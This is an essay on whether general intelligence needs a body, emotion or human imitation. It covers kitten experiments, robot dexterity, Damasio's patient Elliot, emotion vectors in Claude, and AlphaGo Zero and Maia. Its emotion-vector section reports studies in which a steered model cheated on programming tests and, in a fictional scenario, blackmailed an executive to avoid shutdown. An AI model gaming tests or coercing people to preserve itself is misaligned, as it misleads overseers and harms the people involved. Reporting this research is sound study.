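The best-known evidence that learners must move for themselves comes from a 1963 experiment by the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein, published as *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior*. They raised most of their ten pairs of kittens in the dark until the kittens were 8 to 12 weeks old. Each pair then spent three hours a day in a striped drum with a rotating bar across the middle. One kitten walked around in a harness at one end of the bar, while the bar carried the other through the same movements in a small gondola at the opposite end. Both kittens saw almost the same things, but only the first kitten's walking changed what they saw.

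After an average of about 30 hours in the drum, the walkers put out their paws when someone lowered them towards a table. They also blinked at approaching objects and avoided the deep side of a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass over a shallow drop on one side and a deep one on the other. Their passengers did none of this reliably, although their pupils responded to light and their eyes could follow a moving object. They lacked the connection between seeing and moving, but acquired it after two days of freedom in a lit room.

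In 1970, Hein, Held and a colleague let the same kitten walk with one eye open and ride in a gondola with the other open. It could later guide its movements with the first eye but not the second, which suggests that riding had not simply made the kittens in the original experiment sluggish. The psychologist Richard Walk and his colleagues raised a more serious challenge when they found that kittens unable to walk about could still learn to perceive depth if they had interesting moving objects to watch. Attention might therefore explain part of the original result, since a kitten with no control over its view has little reason to look carefully.

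Research on babies suggests that controlling one's own movement does matter for learning some things. In *The Epigenesis of Wariness of Heights* (2013), Dahl and colleagues gave babies who couldn't yet crawl a motorised cart that they could steer. These babies' hearts beat faster when an experimenter lowered them towards the deep side of a visual cliff, but the hearts of babies without a cart did not. Steering the cart helped the babies develop this response before they could crawl.

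The passenger kitten seems rather like a machine that learns from video. If the comparison is fair, such a machine should be able to follow what happens in a scene but have trouble using what it sees to control a body, and a fairly short period of practice might make a large difference. The comparison is limited because even the passenger kittens had crawled, fed and wrestled in the dark for weeks before they entered the drum.

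### Forecasting storms

Machines without bodies have their best record in prediction. Google DeepMind's hurricane model, which has no body, was one of the world's best hurricane forecasters in 2026. The news agency AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) that the model's three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), the meteorologist Michael Lowry reported that, up to 6 September, the model had predicted the paths of that season's storms better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days, and had predicted their strength about as well.

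Computers have forecast the weather without bodies since the 1950s, but older programs calculate it from equations that physicists worked out and programmers entered. DeepMind's model learns its patterns from data. The company said in 2025 that it had trained an earlier version on a reconstruction of past global weather and records of nearly 5,000 cyclones. A system can therefore learn to predict a complicated physical process from recorded measurements, without acting on it or being given the rules.

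A defender of embodiment could point out that the measurements come from satellites, buoys and aircraft, which do for the model roughly what sense organs do for an animal. That is a fair argument for sensors, but not for a body. Human forecasters depend on the same instruments, because they can't predict where a hurricane will be in a few days from what they see and feel outside.

The more important objection is that forecasting hurricanes is only one skill. The model can't tell whether a mug on the edge of a table will fall, so its success doesn't show that a machine could learn everyday physics in the same way. Weather records are also unusually good because meteorologists have measured the same quantities all over the world for decades. Nobody has kept comparable records of how everyday objects move and fall.

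Predicting what will happen also differs from predicting what would happen if you intervened. A falling barometer is a good sign that a storm is coming, but pushing the needle back up won't stop the storm. A system that had only watched barometers and storms might not know this. The simplest way to find out is to push the needle, which is why Ma and Narayanan require an intelligent system to act. Someone has to do the experiment, but other people and language models can then read about the result.

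### What robots could do by late 2026

A system needs some kind of body to act in the physical world. So far, otherwise capable systems that are given a body can use it well only up to a point.

*Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a November survey of robotics, grades robots from Level 0, where a person controls every movement, to Level 5, where the robot can work anywhere with no expert help. At Level 2, a robot carries out one fixed task in a controlled setting while someone watches. At Level 3, it follows instructions in ordinary language and completes multi-step tasks under moderate variation, but a person must be available to step in. The most general robots have reached Level 3. At Level 4, a robot would finish long jobs by itself and recover from routine failures. The survey found no evidence of any robot doing this unattended for a sustained period across a broad range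 of work.

Two sets of results from the end of 2025, now a year old, give an idea of how well machines handle household tasks. The BEHAVIOR Challenge tested software on 50 long household tasks in a realistic simulation. The winning entry scored 26%, including credit for partly finished tasks. The company Physical Intelligence had real robots attempt chores such as washing a greasy frying pan and opening a lock with a key. After separate training for each chore, the robots succeeded in about half of their attempts.

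Long tasks are especially hard because small errors add up. Suppose that clearing a kitchen takes 20 steps and a robot gets each step right 95% of the time. If it can't correct its mistakes, it will finish the job only about 36% of the time (0.95 to the power of 20). To finish nine times out of ten, it would have to get each step right about 99.5% of the time. People don't need to be so accurate, because they notice when a plate is slipping and tighten their grip. The survey identifies the inability to recover from errors as people do as a central weakness of present robots.

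The software in these robots often starts from a model trained on text and images from the internet. It can usually recognise a frying pan and identify what it's for. So the robots' failures are fairly direct evidence that knowing about objects isn't enough to handle them skilfully.

### The missing sense of touch

Rodney Brooks, whose layered robots were an early argument for embodiment, attributes these failures partly to a lack of data about touch. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, he accepts that language models acquired their abilities without the experience of the world that everyone had expected them to need, but he doubts that the same approach will give robots skilful hands.

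His argument starts from three successes of machine learning: speech recognition, image labelling and language models. Each used data in a form that people had already developed for human senses. Telephone companies had worked out which parts of a sound signal a listener needs. Cameras record scenes so that someone elsewhere can look at them, and writing does something similar for speech. But we have no established way to record what a hand feels, store it and play it back to someone else.

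Much information is therefore missing. Brooks cites research that found about 17,000 touch receptors in the hairless skin of a human hand, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. He also describes two videos from a Swedish laboratory. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, though she can still feel with the rest of her hand. She drops matches, fumbles with them and takes about four times as long.

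Yet Figure and Tesla, which build humanoid robots, had announced that they would train their robots mainly on video of people at work. Video shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press. Other developers have people steer robots by remote control, usually with little or no force feedback. Brooks quotes a colleague, Benjie Holson, who estimates that this method is precise to within one to three centimetres. That is enough to fold towels but not to fasten a button.

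The match test is good evidence that touch is valuable, but it doesn't show that touch is indispensable, since the woman did light the match, though she had a lifetime of practice with normal fingers to draw on. Ian Waterman is a harder case for Brooks. At 19, Waterman, an Englishman, lost all sense of touch and of limb position below the neck. He taught himself to walk, write and drive again by watching his limbs and concentrating on every movement. Vision can evidently replace touch to a surprising extent, though only with great effort. Physical Intelligence's robots also support this conclusion, since they relied on cameras and simple pincers and still managed to wash the frying pan, though not every time.

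Brooks's argument about touch is about data, so even if he is right, it doesn't follow that each robot must learn from its own experience, as a kitten does. If engineers could record touch as well as they record sound, a robot could learn from touch recorded from another robot's hands or a person's. Brooks describes an attempt at this by researchers at MIT, who mounted a robot hand in parallel with a human one. The person's fingers move the robot's, and sensors on the robot hand record what it touches.

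Such recordings are expensive. Brooks pointed out in *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* that language models learn from text and video that already existed, whereas robotics companies have to pay people to produce demonstrations. The roboticist Ken Goldberg told The Robot Report that the gap between the text available to chatbots and the data available to robots is 100,000 years, based on how long it would take to read the text on the internet.

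Experts disagree about how soon robots will catch up. Scientific American reports that Brooks expects it to take more than ten years before anyone profits from human-shaped robots with even minimal dexterity, while Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia called it "a few-years-away problem" in March 2025. Both have a commercial interest, since Nvidia supplies the robotics industry and Brooks's own company makes warehouse robots on wheels. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks adds that new research ideas usually take ten to twenty years to produce solid laboratory demonstrations. That supports his forecast only if dexterity needs a new idea. More funding could shorten the wait if dexterity mainly needs more data and better sensors.

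### Whether "general" should include physical skill

The case for a body is strongest for skilled movement and weakest for prediction from good records. Factual knowledge is in between, because a system without a body can learn almost anything that people have written down, but people leave out a great deal that they learned with their hands. An experienced baker can tell when dough has been kneaded enough but may never have described how. A language model can repeat the usual advice about dough, but it may have no way to learn what the baker feels in the dough until someone measures it.

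Some intellectual work also requires knowledge of hands, such as writing instructions for stitching a wound or designing the handle of a saw. A model can learn much of this from what surgeons and carpenters have written about their work, and it can ask people to try out a design. Having hands seems unlikely to help with number theory or contract law.

Whether a machine without a body can count as generally intelligent depends partly on whether missing equipment counts as missing ability. Bakshi defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use skills in any domain, given enough time and information. It would be odd to say that a language model lacks this capacity just because nobody has connected it to a robot arm, since a pianist keeps her musical ability when someone locks the piano. The fair test is to connect the system to a suitable robot and see how well it learns to control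 it. On the evidence so far, present systems would still fall well short of a person, so they lack some of the ability as well as the equipment.

That is a reason to include physical skill in "general" when the claim is that a machine can do whatever people can do. Many people earn their living by cooking, nursing, building or cleaning, and a machine that can do none of these can't substitute for people in general. It could still be general within intellectual work. Doctors can be called general practitioners without being able to perform heart surgery, because everyone knows roughly what range of medicine the title covers. "General intelligence" has no such agreed range, so anyone who says that a machine has it should say whether that includes physical work.

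## Does good decision-making depend on emotion?

In 1985 Paul Eslinger and the neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient, EVR, who did well on almost every test of intelligence but could no longer manage his own life. Damasio, who wrote about him as "Elliot" in *Descartes' Error* (1994), suspected that Elliot decided badly because he no longer felt much about his options. If so, and if the same is true of any mind, a machine without emotions could know a great deal and still make terrible choices.

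### Elliot

Elliot had been a good husband and father with a successful career in business. In his thirties he developed a benign brain tumour, the size of a small orange by the time doctors found it. Surgeons removed the tumour and the brain tissue it had destroyed. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) places the damage in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region on the underside and inner surfaces of the frontal lobes.

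After the operation, Elliot needed prompting to get ready for work. He could still sort a client's documents, but he might spend a whole afternoon deciding whether to arrange them by date, size or relevance. He lost his job, then several others. He put all his savings into a business with a disreputable partner, against his friends' advice, and went bankrupt. He divorced, remarried and divorced again. Choosing a restaurant could take him two hours or more, according to *Executive function in high-functioning autism*.

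Yet his IQ was in the superior range, and his memory, language and attention were normal. One test requires people to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and to notice when the examiner changes the rule. Most people with frontal-lobe damage stick to the old rule, but Elliot adapted easily. He also understood social situations. When researchers asked how someone who had broken a spouse's flower pot might prevent a quarrel, he suggested as many sensible solutions as other people did. After one such session he said, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

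Damasio took some time to notice Elliot's lack of emotion. Elliot described the collapse of his life as calmly as if it had happened to someone else. After looking at pictures of burning houses and drowning people, Elliot said that subjects that had once moved him no longer did. Damasio described his condition as "to know but not to feel".

But one injury can impair both emotion and decision-making without one impairment causing the other, so finding them together doesn't show that good decisions depend on emotion. Damasio needed to explain how feeling could contribute to a decision, and to find a way to test that explanation.

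### How a gut feeling could guide a choice

Damasio's account is the somatic marker hypothesis, from the Greek word for body. Suppose a woman lends money to a charming acquaintance, who disappears with it. On Damasio's account, what she learns from this affects her later decisions as follows:

1. Losing the money produces an emotional response in her body. Her stomach tightens and her heart beats faster.
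2. Her ventromedial prefrontal cortex stores a link between this kind of situation and that bodily state.
3. Years later, another charming acquaintance proposes a business deal. The stored link brings back part of the earlier state.
4. The resulting unease marks the deal as bad, perhaps before she can explain why. She rejects it or examines it more carefully, and has more time to think about better options.

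A person with Elliot's injury would fail at the second or third step. He could list the risks of going into business with a dubious partner, but knowing them wouldn't put him off. Under the hypothesis, the unease only affects which options get serious thought, and how much, and doesn't replace reasoning.

The third step doesn't always involve the body. According to *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of research on knowledge people can't explain, the brain more often takes a shortcut that Damasio calls the "as-if body loop". This shortcut reproduces the effect of a tight stomach without tightening the stomach. So even under Damasio's theory, a decision-maker could often choose without bodily signals, though it may have needed a body to learn the links.

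Some researchers think the body matters even less. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) argues that the evidence is overwhelmingly against bodily responses having an important role in producing emotions, and criticises Damasio for giving them such a role in decisions. One reason to doubt that role is that the brain has to recognise a deal as bad before it can tighten the stomach, so it seems roundabout for the brain to learn this from the stomach.

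### The Iowa Gambling Task

To test the hypothesis, Antoine Bechara, Damasio and others at the University of Iowa devised a card game. The player draws 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card pays a fixed sum, but some also carry a penalty. Players know neither the payoffs nor how long the game will last. Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, list the payoffs for the first ten cards in each deck:

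| Deck | Payment per card | Penalties in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (bad) | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B (bad) | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C (good) | $50 | Five of $50 | +$250 |
| D (good) | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Ten cards from deck B pay $100 each, or $1,000 in total, but the ninth also costs $1,250, so the player loses $250 overall. Ten cards from deck D pay only $50 each, or $500 in total, but the tenth also costs $250, which leaves a profit of $250.

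In the 1994 study, 44 healthy people gradually came to prefer the good decks, while six patients with ventromedial damage kept returning to the bad ones. In 1997 the Iowa researchers repeated the game with ten healthy people and six patients, and measured how much they sweated. The healthy players began to sweat slightly more before drawing from a bad deck, and started avoiding those decks before they could say what was wrong with them. The patients did not sweat more before these draws. Three of the six eventually worked out which decks were bad and still drew from them, much as Elliot could describe a sensible decision without making it.

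The patients' results fit the hypothesis well, but the groups were small. The claim that healthy players make good choices before they know why also depends on how carefully the researchers measured what players knew.

### What the players knew

The Iowa researchers had asked players only general questions about the game. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, asked 20 healthy people the same questions and another 20 much more specific ones. The second group had to rate each deck and estimate what ten cards from it would win or lose. By the time these players were choosing well, what they knew was generally enough to explain their choices. Maia and McClelland concluded that there was no need to assume unconscious bodily signals.

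Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that this experiment had included neither patients nor measurements of sweating. The reply is fair, because conscious knowledge can explain why healthy people choose well but not why patients with the same knowledge choose badly. Maia and McClelland answered that they had offered a simpler explanation of healthy players' behaviour and had not tried to refute the whole hypothesis.

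Another possible explanation is that the patients had trouble revising a first impression. The first eight cards in deck B pay $100 each without a penalty, so players begin by liking the deck and later have to change their minds. Schneider and Koenigs describe experiments in which patients with ventromedial damage had trouble doing this even in much simpler games. In 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the large penalties came early, and similar patients then played about as well as healthy people. This suggests that revising the first impression was the patients' main problem. A lack of warning feelings might explain that problem, but so might a fault in how the brain updates its estimate of what something is worth.

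Other experiments suggest that ventromedial damage affects how people value things. People who prefer apples to pears and pears to plums normally prefer apples to plums, but patients with this damage are less consistent. In one study, they kept choosing a food after they had eaten their fill of it. The damaged region therefore seems to help people keep track of how much they want things, which is closely related to emotion but not obviously the same.

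It is also unclear whether these patients have lost their emotions. Schneider and Koenigs report that the patients felt less regret than other people after a losing gamble in one study, but a normal amount in another. The difference may depend on how far the damage extended sideways. Some patients respond normally when researchers try to put them in a good or bad mood, and many are irritable and easily frustrated. Bechara and Damasio suggested that the injury mainly affects emotions about what might happen and spares reactions to what has just happened. That would fit a patient who invests recklessly but is still annoyed when he loses, though Elliot seemed to feel little even after a loss.

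The healthy players weren't such good decision-makers either. Chiu and colleagues reanalysed Maia and McClelland's data and found that players who answered the general questions drew an average of 27 cards from deck B and only 14 from deck A, although the two decks lose equally in the long run. Deck B was almost as popular as deck D. People seemed to like decks that usually paid without a penalty and to give too little weight to a rare large loss, so if gut feelings guided them, they did so rather badly. Still, the same players drew 58.6 of their 100 cards from the good decks, which at the payoffs above would earn them an average of about $430. Chiu and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that there is probably no such thing as a foresighted strategy under uncertainty.

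### Emotion as a value function

In his 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever used a case like Elliot's to explain what emotions might do. As he remembered it, a man lost all his emotions after a stroke or accident. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that emotion is "some kind of a value function thing", meaning part of a running estimate of how well things are going, and that evolution built it into people.

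A critic of the interview doubted that anyone could function at all without emotion, and asked whether the injury had also damaged the man's thinking. If Sutskever meant Elliot, both doubts are reasonable. Elliot had a tumour, not a stroke, and Damasio reports that he still had rare, brief outbursts of anger. The damage also extended deep into his right frontal lobe. His case is therefore weaker evidence than Sutskever's version, in which the man loses his emotions and apparently nothing else. The proposal may still be right, because the studies of patients' preferences connect the damaged region with judging value.

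Sutskever thinks emotions are useful partly because they are simple. Simple mechanisms tend to work in a wider range of situations than complicated ones, though complicated ones can be very good at a particular task. Our emotions evolved mostly in earlier mammals, yet they still help us choose jobs and partners in a very different world. They also sometimes mislead us. Sutskever gave the example of hunger, if that counts as an emotion, which guides people badly when food is always available.

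An example shows what a value function adds. Suppose a program builds a website in 1,000 steps and gets a reward of 1 if the site works and 0 if it doesn't. At each step it chooses between two options, but only the choice at step 20 affects the outcome. Option A is an unsuitable database, which guarantees failure. Option B gives a 50% chance of success. The program chooses at random at first, so a quarter of its attempts succeed.

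If the program gets feedback only at the end, it has to find out which of the 1,000 choices made the difference. Every successful attempt includes option B at step 20, but after three successes, about 250 of the other 999 choices will also have gone the same way every time by coincidence. It takes about 11 successes for that number to fall to one. If one in four attempts succeeds, that is about 44 attempts, or 44,000 steps.

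With an accurate value function, the program estimates its chance of success at 0.25 just before step 20. The estimate falls to 0 if the program chooses A and rises to 0.5 if it chooses B. None of the other choices changes it. The program can therefore identify A as a mistake the first time it chooses it, and can abandon the attempt after 20 steps.

The comparison between 44,000 steps and 20 is unfair in one respect, because it leaves out the learning needed to get the value function. The program might need thousands of earlier attempts at similar jobs to learn one. If the function were less accurate, its estimate might not fall until step 100, which would leave 100 choices to investigate. Patel mentioned that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, had found it difficult to train a model to judge unfinished work. A programmer who starts with a bad idea can go back and correct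 it, so an attempt that looks hopeless may still succeed. Sutskever thought that deep learning could overcome this difficulty. People inherit some of what they need from evolution, so a child doesn't need thousands of falls to find out that pain is bad.

Later in the interview, Sutskever conceded that a system without a value function can do anything that a system with one can, "just more slowly". This is true in the website example, because the program finds the bad database either way.

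However, the concession is about learning, and Elliot also had trouble choosing. Suppose a plan involves ten decisions with three options each. Someone who can't judge a plan without imagining how it ends would have to go through all 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible plans. Someone who can tell roughly which option is best at each stage makes only 30 judgements. A person who spends an afternoon choosing how to sort documents may know all the options but lack a quick sense that one is good enough.

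### Emotion-like patterns inside language models

A language model has to track characters' emotions and motives to continue human writing well, and it may have developed internal patterns for doing so.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for such patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had it write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. Then they recorded the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. For desperation, for example, they averaged the activations for the desperation stories, subtracted the average across all the emotions, and did some cleaning up. This gave them an "emotion vector", a pattern of activity characteristic of desperation.

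These patterns respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user wrote cheerfully that a painkiller had worked and asked for more. When the researchers changed the dose from 1,000 milligrams to a life-threatening 8,000, the "terrified" pattern became stronger.

Finding a pattern that represents an emotion in a model's activations doesn't show that the pattern affects what the model writes. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes detecting an emotion in the activations from changing the model's output. To test for an effect, researchers add an emotion vector to the activations while the model is running, a technique called steering.

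Sofroniew and colleagues first steered the model's preferences. They asked it to choose between pairs of activities and gave each activity an Elo score, as in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by an average of 212 points, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual chess scale, an activity compared with an equally rated one would go from winning half the time to winning about 77% of the time with "blissful" added, or about 15% with "hostile".

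The researchers then gave the model programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. In one, it had to add up long lists of numbers faster than the programming language allowed. The model could admit that this was impossible or cheat by writing a program that passed the tests without doing the job. Across seven such tasks, the model cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers suppressed the "desperate" vector and about 70% of the time when they strengthened it. Strengthening the "calm" vector reduced cheating. In one case with the "desperate" vector strengthened, the model noticed that the test lists were evenly spaced, checked just ten numbers and used a shortcut that would give wrong answers for many other lists. Its written reasoning contained no obvious sign of desperation.

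Strengthening an emotion didn't always strengthen its effect. In a fictional scenario, the model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive who was having an affair. A little added anger made blackmail more common, but with a lot, the model sometimes told the whole company about the affair, which left it with nothing to threaten the executive with. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) also reports effects that didn't simply grow with the strength of the emotion. Some emotions improved the tested models' abilities, and some made the models safer.

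Steering also works on much smaller systems. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports measurable changes in all nine models tested, including GPT-2 from 2019. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) found emotional patterns that were consistent across several languages.

The experiment closest to Damasio's work is in *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026), by Jared Glover of CapSen Robotics. Glover used a small Google model with about a billion parameters. The model made good choices 52% of the time when it had only a written description of relevant past experiences, and 80% of the time when Glover also added part of the emotional pattern that those experiences had produced. The pattern alone had no reliable effect on the model's choices, only 22% of which were good.

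Glover presents this as a replication of Damasio's main finding, comparing the description-only model to the patient. The parallel is interesting but loose. The patient had brain damage, while the model had no equivalent damage and, with only a billion parameters, would use information poorly anyway. The added pattern came from the same experiences as the description, so it may have helped just by drawing attention to the relevant facts. The result would be more impressive if the same method improved a leading model's decisions.

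These patterns also differ greatly from human emotions. Someone who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a joke. Sofroniew and colleagues found no such lasting mood in Claude, only patterns relevant to the text it was processing or about to produce. The model used the same patterns for its own replies, for the user and for characters in stories. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore use the term "functional emotions" and take no position on whether the model feels anything.

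Steering shows that emotion-like patterns can influence a model's decisions, but not that good decisions depend on them. To show that, researchers would have to remove the patterns and find that the model made worse decisions. When Sofroniew and colleagues suppressed the "desperate" pattern, the model cheated less, so it seems to be better off without at least that one.

### Feeling, function or speed

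The evidence about emotion could mean that good decisions require felt emotion, that they require something that does the same job, or that emotion only speeds up learning.

The claim that good decision-making depends on felt emotion has the least support. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a version of the Iowa Gambling Task to five language models and 120 people. They changed the wording and payoffs so that the models couldn't rely on having read about the game. All five models did better than the people, and at least four also learned faster. Four came close to two standard computer strategies. One of these strategies usually picks the deck with the best results so far and occasionally tries another at random. It can be written in a few lines of code, and nobody supposes that it involves feeling.

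This shows that a player can do well at the Iowa Gambling Task without feelings, even if people normally use theirs. But success at a card game doesn't guarantee good judgement elsewhere, as Elliot's test results show. In Li and colleagues' second game, players saw ten boxes in two colours, guessed which colour hid a coin and staked some of their points on the guess. When six boxes were one colour and four the other, people typically staked about 25% of their points. The two most successful models staked about 90%, whatever the odds. A player with 100 points who stakes 90 at those six-to-four odds gains 18 on average, compared with 5 for a stake of 25, but has a 40% chance of being left with only 10. Staking 90% makes sense for someone who wants the highest average score, but it would be a disastrous way to manage savings.

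A fear of ruin would discourage bets that risk it, but so would a rule that counted ruin as very bad. It is therefore more plausible that good decisions depend on the function emotions serve than that they depend on feeling. Any system that has to choose among many options in limited time needs a way to judge them before it knows how they will turn out. Human emotions seem to do part of this, and so does the position score in a chess program. The values used to judge the options don't have to be human ones either.

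Human emotions may not be an especially good way to make decisions. *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making* (2021) reports less biased and more rational choices after ventromedial damage. The study included 33 healthy people and 17 patients with damage to the inner part of the frontal lobes, one of whom had ventromedial damage on both sides. But in other experiments, described by Schneider and Koenigs, patients with ventromedial damage were more likely than healthy people to gamble to avoid a loss while playing safe with a gain, a well-known inconsistency. Perhaps the same injury removes some biases and strengthens others. Either way, an engineer who copied human emotions would probably copy some mistakes too.

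The claim that emotion only speeds up learning is right about systems that can practise as often as they like. A program can build 44 failed websites and lose only computing time. Where mistakes are expensive or irreversible, slower learning may come too late. Elliot could not go bankrupt repeatedly to find out which business partners to avoid, and a machine in charge of someone's savings shouldn't learn that way either. It would need good estimates of value before it started, whether from human writing, simulated practice or rules written by its developers.

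## Does machine ability come from imitating people?

A machine can acquire good judgement by copying people who have it, or by practising and finding out what works. Language models start by copying, since their first task is to predict what people wrote. This doesn't necessarily limit them to human ability or make them like us, because imitation is a way of training a system, while resemblance is a fact about how the trained system behaves. Resemblance can also arise without imitation. For example, two strangers may lean their ladders at the same angle because a steeper ladder tips and a shallower one slips.

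### Two ways to learn Go

Board games are the clearest case, because researchers can measure both how well a program plays and how often it chooses the move that a person chose. In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go from the rules and games against itself. It trained in a loop:

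1. A neural network looks at the board, gives each possible move a probability, and estimates who will win. That estimate is a value function.
2. The program uses these guesses to explore 1,600 simulated continuations. This search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess.
3. The program plays a whole game against itself in this way, recording which moves the search preferred and who won.
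4. An algorithm adjusts the network so that its guesses move closer to the search's preferences and the real result. The next search therefore starts from better guesses.

Suppose AlphaGo Zero's network gives move A a probability of 0.7 and move B 0.3, but the search spends 400 simulations on A and 1,200 on B because B keeps getting good results. The network's new training targets might then be 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B. The penalty for deviating from these targets has the same logarithmic form as the penalty in text prediction. So AlphaGo Zero also learns by imitation in a sense, but it imitates the improved move choices from its own search.

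For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on games between human amateurs. They tested how often each network's top-ranked move matched the move a professional had played.

| Network | Professional moves predicted |
|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% |
| Trained by self-play for 3 days | 49.0% |
| Larger network, trained by self-play for 40 days | 51.3% |

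The network trained on human games predicted professionals' moves better than the self-play program did, but it played worse. The self-play program was beating it within 24 hours of training. After three days, the self-play program also won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. According to the paper's table of results, the self-play network also had a smaller error in predicting who would win professional games (0.177 against 0.207), though this contradicts a sentence in the manuscript.

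These figures show that superhuman Go didn't require imitating people, and that a good deal of resemblance to human play can arise without imitation. A network that had never seen a human game picked the professional's exact move about half the time, on a board with 361 points. It also rediscovered several corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to prefer some that nobody had known. But AlphaGo Zero learned about "ladders", long chains of forced captures that can run across the board, only late in its training, whereas human beginners learn about them early.

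The earlier programs, which learned from human games, also surpassed human players. The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol began by learning to predict expert moves and then improved through self-play. Its successor, AlphaGo Master, also used human data and won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. The larger AlphaGo Zero then beat Master 89 games to 11, so starting from human games had perhaps become a slight disadvantage, but at a level far above any person.

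### A chess program that makes human mistakes

Chess researchers have also built a program to resemble people rather than beat them. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine neural networks that predict a player's next move and chance of winning. Each network learned from 12 million online games between players in a narrow band of ratings, and the bands ranged from about 1100 (weak) to 1900 (strong for an amateur).

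The researchers compared Maia with two families of engines. Stockfish searches possible continuations and scores them with rules that experts wrote. Leela is a public version of AlphaZero, which extended AlphaGo Zero's method to chess. The table gives the range across selected versions of each program, using the human rating that each version predicted best.

| Program | What it aims for | Human moves predicted |
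|---|---|---|
| Maia | The move a person would play | 50.8–52.9% |
| Leela | Winning | 26.3–46.0% |
| Stockfish | Winning | 35.4–41.1% |

Nobody could score close to 100% on this test, because players with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position. Maia's advantage is also larger in one respect than the totals show, because each network was most accurate for players close to the rating it had trained on, which means it had learned how players at that level differ from others. Maia also predicted serious mistakes better than Leela did. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine networks with one that takes account of both players' ratings, and it predicted human moves better still, especially mistakes.

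Chess websites usually make an engine beatable by limiting how far ahead it can search. This makes it weaker without making it play like a weak person. Every limited version of Stockfish predicted the moves of 1900-rated players better than those of 1100-rated players. Even for fairly weak players, one of Stockfish's strongest settings gave the best predictions. The strongest version of Leela, another engine, matched people's moves 46.0% of the time, compared with 26.3% for the weakest. People at every level try to play good moves, and many good moves are obvious, such as recapturing a piece. A program that gets better at chess will therefore agree with people more often, up to a point.

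Searching ahead is a large part of what makes chess programs strong, but it made Maia worse at predicting human moves. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added search to Maia, its prediction accuracy was 5 to 10 percentage points lower than without search.

### Learning from text or from consequences

Chess and Go have exact rules and a clear winner, and they are easy to practise. Most of what people do has none of these features, so success in games doesn't settle how a machine should learn everything else. Two prominent researchers disagreed about this in the autumn of 2025.

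Richard Sutton, who helped to found the field of reinforcement learning, made his case in an interview that Patel published as *Richard Sutton* in September. He thinks language models are the wrong foundation for intelligence. They are about "mimicking people", he said, when an intelligent system has to work out for itself what to do. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and a goal is what makes one action better than another.
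2. A language model learns what a person would say in a situation. It doesn't learn what would happen if it acted.
3. Predicting text sets no goal in the world, so nothing counts as the right thing to say.
4. Prior knowledge is a first guess at the truth. If there is no right answer to guess at, what the model has learned from text can't be prior knowledge.
5. So developers should start with agents that try things, observe the consequences and keep learning throughout their lives.

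Sutton also drew on his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that building human knowledge into programs has repeatedly helped at first, but that general methods making better use of growing computer power later overtook those programs. He expects such methods to overtake language models too, because language models depend on a limited supply of human text.

The second step is too strong, because the training text is full of reports of what happened when people did things. A model that completes "She dropped the glass on the tiles and it" with "shattered" has made a prediction about the world, even though it can't drop a glass to check.

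The fourth step has a more serious problem, because it applies only while the model does nothing but predict text. Patel pointed out that developers also train language models to solve mathematical problems with right or wrong answers, and that these models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is different because it consists of working out the consequences of assumptions, while an agent has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world from experience. That may limit what this kind of training can achieve. But he had already accepted that people can give an agent prior knowledge once there is a goal to check it against. Training with rewards provides that goal, so by his own account, what a model copied from text can serve as a first guess.

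Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, replied in a blog post on 1 October, *Animals vs Ghosts* (Karpathy, 2025), and then in an interview that Patel published as *Andrej Karpathy* later that month. He thinks Sutton wants to build animals, and that animals are a misleading model because they don't start from nothing. A newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, an ability it got from evolution rather than from trial and error. Karpathy sees no practical way for engineers to rerun evolution.

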